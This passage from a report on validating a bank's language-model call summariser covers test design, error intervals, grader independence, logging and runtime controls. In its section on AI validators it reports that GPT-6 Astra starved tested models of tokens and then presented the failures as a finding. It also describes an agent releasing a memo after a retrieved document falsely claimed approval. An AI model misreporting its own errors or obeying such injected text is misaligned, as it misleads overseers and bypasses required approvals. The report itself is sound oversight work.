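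A validator can also estimate how likely the search is to find a new kind of failure. Suppose it has found 60 failures, which reviewers sort into 14 kinds, six of which have appeared only once. The chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is then about 6/60, or 10%, according to an estimate that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The estimate holds only if the validator generates all the tests in the same way, so it does not apply to a search that keeps changing direction.

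The answer also depends on how finely the reviewers sort the failures. *ProbeLLM* (2026) found a correlation of 0.864 between a model's error rate and the number of kinds of failure, and took this as a sign that weaker models fail in more varied ways. That may be true, but the number of kinds could also rise because the search found more failures to sort.

Another check is to have two teams search separately. If one finds 12 kinds of failure, the other finds 10, and 8 of these are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8, or 15. The teams have found 14 between them, so perhaps one remains. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to miss the same failures, as they might if they use the same language model to write their tests.

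The validator can also test the search by planting faults in a copy of the application. The copy might ignore everything after the fortieth minute, or drop any promise made by a second agent. If the search finds only four of ten planted faults, its failure to find new faults in the real application is very weak evidence that none exist.

A defensible stopping rule would combine these checks, and the validator should write it down before testing begins. The rule could require a minimum number of tests for every failure the bank considers serious, a search that finds at least nine of ten planted faults, and a fresh batch of 300 tests, from at least two methods, that reveals no new kind of serious failure. By the earlier rule of three, such a batch would suggest that fewer than 1% of further tests of the same sort would reveal one. The validator has to fix the batch size in advance, because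 anyone who keeps testing until 300 tests in a row reveal nothing new will eventually get such a run by chance.

If a batch reveals a new serious failure, the search resumes, and the developers' fix needs testing too. If the bank runs out of time or money before the search meets all its conditions, the validator should report which ones it did not meet. The bank can then restrict the summariser to match, for instance by not using it on calls with more than one agent until somebody has properly tested it on them.

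## What tools for effective challenge would need to provide

If the validator finds that the summariser mishandles withdrawn promises, that finding protects customers only if someone acts on it. The developers have to accept that the failure is real, and someone has to be able to delay the launch or restrict the summariser's use until they fix it. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and OCC still make effective challenge depend on expertise, independence and influence.

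### Expertise, independence and influence

Software helps most with expertise. It can calculate a margin of error, write hundreds of test calls, or warn a validator who has counted ten runs of one call as ten separate calls. But it can't determine which words count as a promise at this bank. An experienced complaints handler knows whether customers and colleagues treat an agent's "leave that with me" as a commitment.

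Independence depends partly on access, which software can control. It can hide the validator's test calls from the developers, and log every run so that nobody can repeat a test until it passes and report only the last result. But a validator whose bonus depends on how many applications the bank launches has a reason to pass the summariser, whatever software they use. SR 26-2 says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk department. A separate department that only reran the developers' tests would add little. The guidance still asks for independence, and mentions conflicts between the incentives of developers and validators.

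A validator's influence has to come almost entirely from the bank. The bank's release software could block any version that the validator hasn't approved, but the head of complaints could still persuade someone in the technology department to switch the check off. The bank therefore has to decide who may overrule the validator, and require that person to give a written reason. A tool can at least record the validators' requests and the bank's responses. If validators asked for 40 changes last year and the bank made three, either the validators lack influence or most of their requests were poor, and senior managers should find out which.

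### The specification

The differences between a scorecard and a text generator suggest eight requirements for a validator's tools. Most also make sense for a scorecard, but a bank can sometimes do without them there because defaults eventually reveal a bad scorecard.

| Requirement | Reason | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A written statement of permitted use and unacceptable errors | The vendor built the language model for no particular task, so the bank has to define success | Two people use the statement to judge the same 20 summaries and mostly agree |
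| Tests the developers have not seen | Developers can adjust a prompt until it passes any test they know | The error rate is similar on a fresh set of calls |
| Challengers, including a simpler method and human work | An error rate means little without an alternative | The validation report gives results for all of them on the same calls |
| Graders independent of the tested model | A related grader may share the summariser's mistakes | People have labelled a sample of this summariser's output, and the report gives the grader's error rates on it |
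| A margin of error on every figure | Samples are small, and one call can produce different summaries | Someone else can recalculate it from the saved results |
| Severity as well as frequency | The most expensive failures may be too rare to appear in a random sample | Every serious failure has its own test and its own limit |
| A record that permits replay | The text varies between runs, and the vendor may replace the language model | A second validator picks 20 old summaries and reconstructs how the application produced them |
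| Retesting when any part changes | A small change can alter the output in ways nobody expects | Changing one line of the prompt in a test copy cancels its approval |

An auditor could carry out most of these checks in a few days, apart from drawing and labelling the fresh calls.

### Testing the summariser

The head of complaints asks to use the summariser for all 50,000 monthly calls, and the validator starts by getting the permitted use in writing. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC suggests in its November framework that banks may document the permitted use before deployment and again after a material change. The hypothetical bank will let staff settle complaints from a summary unless the customer disputes what the agent said. It counts a summary as wrong if it omits a promise, invents one, or reports a withdrawn promise as still standing. It will accept such errors in at most 5%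 of calls overall and 15% of any difficult type of call that the validator names in advance. The bank has to set these limits before anyone sees the results, because people who have already seen a 6% error rate can easily decide that it is good enough.

The validator names withdrawn promises as a difficult type. The developers then stop making changes, and the validator draws 600 random calls from the next two weeks, so nobody could have adjusted the prompt to suit them. Two employees listen to each call separately and list its promises before they see a summary, which takes 600 hours in total at 30 minutes per call for each employee. An agent withdraws a promise in only 12 of these calls, so the validator searches other transcripts from the same weeks for phrases such as "actually, I can't", listens to the recordings to confirm, and collects 90 more such calls.

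Two challengers are based on the same calls. One is an extractive method, which copies sentences from the transcript and which Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest as a simpler benchmark. The other is the set of notes that agents already write after each call. The validator collects these notes before telling the agents about the comparison, because people usually take more care when they know someone is checking.

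| | Wrong in 600 random calls (95% interval) | Wrong in 90 calls with a withdrawn promise (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Summariser | 3.0% (1.9% to 4.7%) | 30% (22% to 40%) |
| Extractive method | 5.5% (3.9% to 7.6%) | 70% (60% to 78%) |
| Agents' notes | 4.0% (2.7% to 5.9%) | 7% (3% to 14%) |

On random calls, the summariser meets the bank's limit and is about as accurate as the agents' notes. If the validator had tested only random calls, the bank would probably have approved it. On the 90 calls with withdrawn promises, the summariser does far worse than the notes. Only the summariser was wrong in 23 of these calls, and only the notes were wrong in 2, a gap of 23 percentage points (interval 14 to 33). Without the notes for comparison, the developers could have argued that such calls are simply hard. The extractive method does worst of all, which gives the bank a reason to pay for a language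 model.

The percentages don't show which failure costs the bank most. If agents withdraw a promise in 2% of calls and the summariser gets 30% of those wrong, about 300 summaries a month will be wrong in this way. If each error leads the bank to pay a $40 refund it had refused, it loses $12,000 a month. Suppose the validator also tests 300 calls in which customers reported stolen money and finds no failures. By the earlier calculation, failures too rare to appear in that test could still cost the bank up to about $100,000 a month. The next hundred hours of listening should probably go to the stolen-money calls. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

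The validator doesn't need an automated grader to decide on the launch, because people have labelled every call here. After launch, a grader could score all 50,000 summaries a month, with a correction for its errors. It should preferably come from a different vendor than the summariser's language model. *Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services* (Szpruch, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2026) warns that fluent mistakes can still get past a grader based on a language model, because it judges whether a text seems reasonable. The paper calls for fixed rules to check anything exact. Ordinary code could confirm that every dollar amount in a summary also appears in the transcript, but it couldn't detect that the summary had left out a promise.

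### Records and retesting

A validator who reports an error should be able to show how it arose. For each test summary, the record should include the transcript, the full prompt, the settings, the versions of the language model and the transcription software, and the text before and after filtering. It should also include a copy of the product terms, since a link may later lead to a newer version. These records contain customers' complaints, so the bank has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

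Szpruch and colleagues propose a similar trace for agents, with an entry for every step. The entries include human approvals and the scores that the software compared with its thresholds. A score is more useful than "passed" because it shows whether the system passed easily or narrowly.

With such a record, a second validator can rescore the saved summaries exactly. Running the application again is less exact, and is impossible once the vendor retires the language model. The contract should therefore require the vendor to give notice of a change and keep both versions available for a period, so the validator can run both on the same calls.

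Bhattacharyya and colleagues also want validators to compare the developers' environment with the one staff use, since the same prompt and settings can produce different text in each. Suppose 50 transcripts lead to 2 wrong summaries in the developers' environment and 9 in the staff environment, perhaps because somebody installed an old filter. The validator's results from the developers' environment would not apply to what staff see, however careful the testing.

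Szpruch and colleagues would repeat the tests after any change to the language model, prompt, tools or memory, after the bank gives the system more authority, and after incidents or signs of drift. Memory includes the documents an application retrieves, so a change to a marketing leaflet could trigger a retest of the summariser. Fifty calls about the product would probably be enough for that retest, and spending 600 hours on it would be excessive. A new language model, however, needs fresh random calls and a fresh set of withdrawn promises.

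The vendor may also change the language model without telling the bank. Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest storing the original response distributions and repeating the same requests later. The bank should compare each new distribution with the original as well as with the previous one. If five updates in a row each make another 3% of summaries incomplete, each distance from the previous version is 0.03, which may be mistaken for chance, but the distance from the original grows to 0.15.

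### A finding that developers can dispute

After these tests, the validator might write:

> Summaries from version 14 are not reliable when an agent withdraws a promise. In 27 of 90 such calls (30%, 95% interval 22% to 40%), the summary reported the promise as still standing. The limit is 15%. Agents' own notes were wrong in 6 of the same 90. We expect about 300 summaries of such calls a month, but the number could be between 160 and 570, because our random sample contained only 12 such calls. We found the 90 calls by searching for set phrases and may have missed withdrawals worded differently. We have not identified the cause. Until a later version passes on new calls, staff should read the rest of the transcript before paying any refund that a summary mentions.

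The developers might reply that in 9 of the 27 failures the agent only said "let me check I can do that", which they don't regard as withdrawing a promise. Without those 9 calls, the error rate is 18 of 81, or 22%, and the interval starts at 14.5%, so the summariser might be within the limit.

That is a good objection, but the validator can answer it. Agents used the same phrase in 6 calls that the summariser got right. Removing all 15 calls with the phrase leaves 18 errors in 75 calls, or 24%, with an interval of 16% to 35%, which is still above the limit. If the two sides still disagree about the phrase, the bank can put the question to people who handle complaints, preferably without telling them which answer favours which side.

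The developers could also object that the 90 calls are unusual because a search found them. The only independent evidence is the 12 calls from the random sample. The summariser got 4 of those wrong, which is consistent with the 30% but also with any error rate from 14% to 61%. More random calls would settle the matter, but listening to them would take a lot of time.

Finally, they might say that they have already fixed the problem by adding the line "check whether the agent later withdrew any promise" to the prompt. Garcia-Lorite and Merino measure the effect of such a control as the share of bad outcomes it removes:

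effectiveness = 1 − (failure rate with the control / failure rate without it)

Their album experiment shows how much wording can matter. At the lowest temperature, adding "I don't like The Dark Side of the Moon" reduced that album's share of the answers from 90% to zero, an effectiveness of 100%. "I don't like Pink Floyd" reduced it to 18%, an effectiveness of 80%, although the album is by Pink Floyd. Calling the album overrated reduced it to 74%, an effectiveness of 18%.

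Suppose the new line reduces the summariser's errors from 27 to 11 on the original 90 calls, an effectiveness of about 60%. The developers have seen those calls, so the validator collects 90 new ones and finds 17 errors, or 19%, with an interval of 12% to 28%. The new version is probably better, but the validator can't yet say whether it meets the limit. The validator also needs to recheck the random calls, because a language model told to watch for withdrawals may report some that never happened.

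### Existing tools

Free software can already do much of the routine work. Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, is particularly good for record-keeping and statistics. A test in Inspect consists of a set of inputs, a procedure for producing outputs and a scorer. Inspect can repeat each input several times, calculate standard errors, and save a log of the model, settings, inputs, outputs and scores.

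However, the log covers only what passes through Inspect. If the summariser fetches product terms on the bank's own server, the bank has to add them to the log. By default, Inspect's standard language-model grader uses the model under test, so a hurried validator could end up with a grader that isn't independent.

Moonshot, from the AI Verify Foundation in Singapore, combines ready-made benchmarks with red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. It can connect to a whole application, which suits a bank better than testing the language model alone. The bank would still have to supply its own customer calls, because developers can also see public benchmarks, and few of those benchmarks resemble calls such as a complaint about a late fee.

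The same foundation ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot in 2025, pairing 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Participants found that they had to work out what to test for each application, and that suitable test data rarely existed. Checking only the final output was sometimes not enough, and looking at intermediate steps helped them find the causes of errors. They considered language models necessary for grading at scale, provided that people designed them carefully and calibrated them. These lessons come from experience, not a controlled comparison. They apply well to the summariser, since most of the work of validating it is in defining promises and listening for them.

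NIST's 2026 draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluation describes practices for choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. It would help a bank state its objectives, report margins of error and keep records. But an automated benchmark needs a scoring rule that a computer can apply, and for summaries, the hard part is agreeing on that rule.

### AI systems as validators

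A bank might try to avoid the 600 hours of listening by having an AI system challenge the model. The system could read every transcript, write thousands of test calls and repeat the work overnight whenever the vendor updates its language model. It could also test explanations that a small validation team would never have time for.

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI ran a comparable test, giving six language models 11 tasks from its own employees' work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgment.

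In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An AI validator might make the same mistake by accidentally cutting off each transcript after 5,000 words and then reporting that the summariser ignores the ends of long calls.

Newer versions also fell short. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two and four other models on real Epoch tasks, and none met the standard for an employee. A bank should look for weaknesses that matter in its own work. For example, an AI validator might trace one invented refund to the product terms and stop looking for other causes. It might also underrate the agents' notes, which served as the challenger that exposed the problem with withdrawn promises, if it was built on the summariser's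 language model, since language models sometimes favour their own output.

Another experiment tested AI agents on open-ended research. According to Research & Development World, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 for model access to work on the main question of an unpublished paper. The paper's authors then graded the results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* concludes that such work remains difficult for agents, though the researchers call this tentative and plan to test newer models.

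A bank could use the same design by giving an AI system an application that its own staff have just validated, without showing it their report, and having the staff grade what the system finds. It could also plant faults and count how many the system detects. If the system finds nine out of ten and people find six, the bank should use the system to search for faults, regardless of its scores at Epoch.

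Even a much better AI validator would not settle whether its findings influence the bank's decisions. When the head of complaints rejects a finding, someone has to defend it and, if the bank launches anyway, answer for it later. The bank also needs to check the validator's independence, because the same company may sell both the validator and the summariser's language model. For now, it seems sensible to let AI systems write tests and look for failures, while employees decide what counts as a promise and check the labels by listening.

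### Runtime controls and approval before use

Some model-risk specialists want banks to rely more on controls that operate while a system is running. They are mostly thinking of agents, which can change records and send messages as well as write text. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025) go furthest in *MI9*, a framework from Barclays' model-risk department, where they speak of "shifting the locus of assurance to runtime safety". *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar case but includes no implementation or experiments.

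Szpruch and colleagues give the most detailed version of this argument for banks. They argue that people can phrase requests in so many ways that nobody can test every sequence of steps in advance. Average results may look fine while a particular run skips an approval. They also doubt that human review can make up for this, because reviewers work too slowly and often see only the final output or a compressed summary.

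The main example is an agent that drafts a memo on a company's application for credit. The agent counts some of the company's earnings twice, so the coverage ratio, which measures how comfortably the company can meet its payments, comes out at 2.82 instead of 1.82. The figure looks plausible, so a language-model grader passes it. In another run, a retrieved document says "credit committee approval has been granted", and the agent releases the memo. In the proposed design, a separate calculator recomputes the ratio, and the software cannot release the memo without a logged human approval. Enforcing approval in software is much safer than asking for it in the prompt, because it works whether or not the language model follows the instruction.

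Such controls suit a ratio, which has one correct value, or an approval, which either exists or doesn't. The summariser's worst errors are harder to catch this way. Szpruch and colleagues put summarisation in the lowest of their four risk tiers, where the controls are mainly read-only access, logging, checks on outputs and human review before any important step. But they also worry about reviewers like the complaints staff, who see a compressed account of a call they never heard. One of their criteria for choosing a tier is how easily the bank can detect and reverse a failure, and by that criterion a summariser that omits promises probably belongs in a higher tier.

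The bank also needs to validate runtime controls before relying on them. Suppose it adds a rule that sends a summary to a reviewer whenever the transcript contains a phrase such as "actually, I can't". The validator can't test this rule on the 90 calls with withdrawn promises, because those calls were found by searching for the same phrases. In the random sample, the rule flags 9 of the 12 calls with a withdrawn promise. If reviewers correct every flagged error, about 75 of the 300 wrong summaries a month will still get through. With only 12 calls, however, the rule's true detection rate could be anywhere from 47% to 91%.

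Szpruch and colleagues hope to save work by validating each capability once, such as extracting facts from long documents, and reusing the evidence in other applications. They would reassess the capability when a new use involves, for example, more open inputs or greater potential harm. The bank should be quick to decide that a new use needs this reassessment. For instance, good results on one of their examples, summarising the documents that customers provide to prove who they are, are weak evidence that a model can summarise complaint calls. Unlike a passport, a call can include a refund offer that is later withdrawn.

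Their programme still includes tests of each capability and of the combined workflow before deployment, and they concede that logs can't show whether a workflow is conceptually sound. Garcia-Lorite and Merino also recommend runtime controls, but still see value in earlier validation because it reduces uncertainty about behaviour that a bank can foresee. The impossibility of testing everything is a weaker argument against approval than it first appears, because banks don't test scorecards on every possible borrower either.

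The main objection to relying on runtime controls alone is that the evidence of errors would come from real customers' cases. At 300 wrong summaries a month, a bank that noticed the problem after three months would already have made the same mistake 900 times. In SR 26-2, regulators do allow banks to use a model before validation is complete if there is an urgent need, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. A bank that urgently needed the summariser could, for example, start with 500 calls a month and have staff listen to every recording before they settle the complaint.
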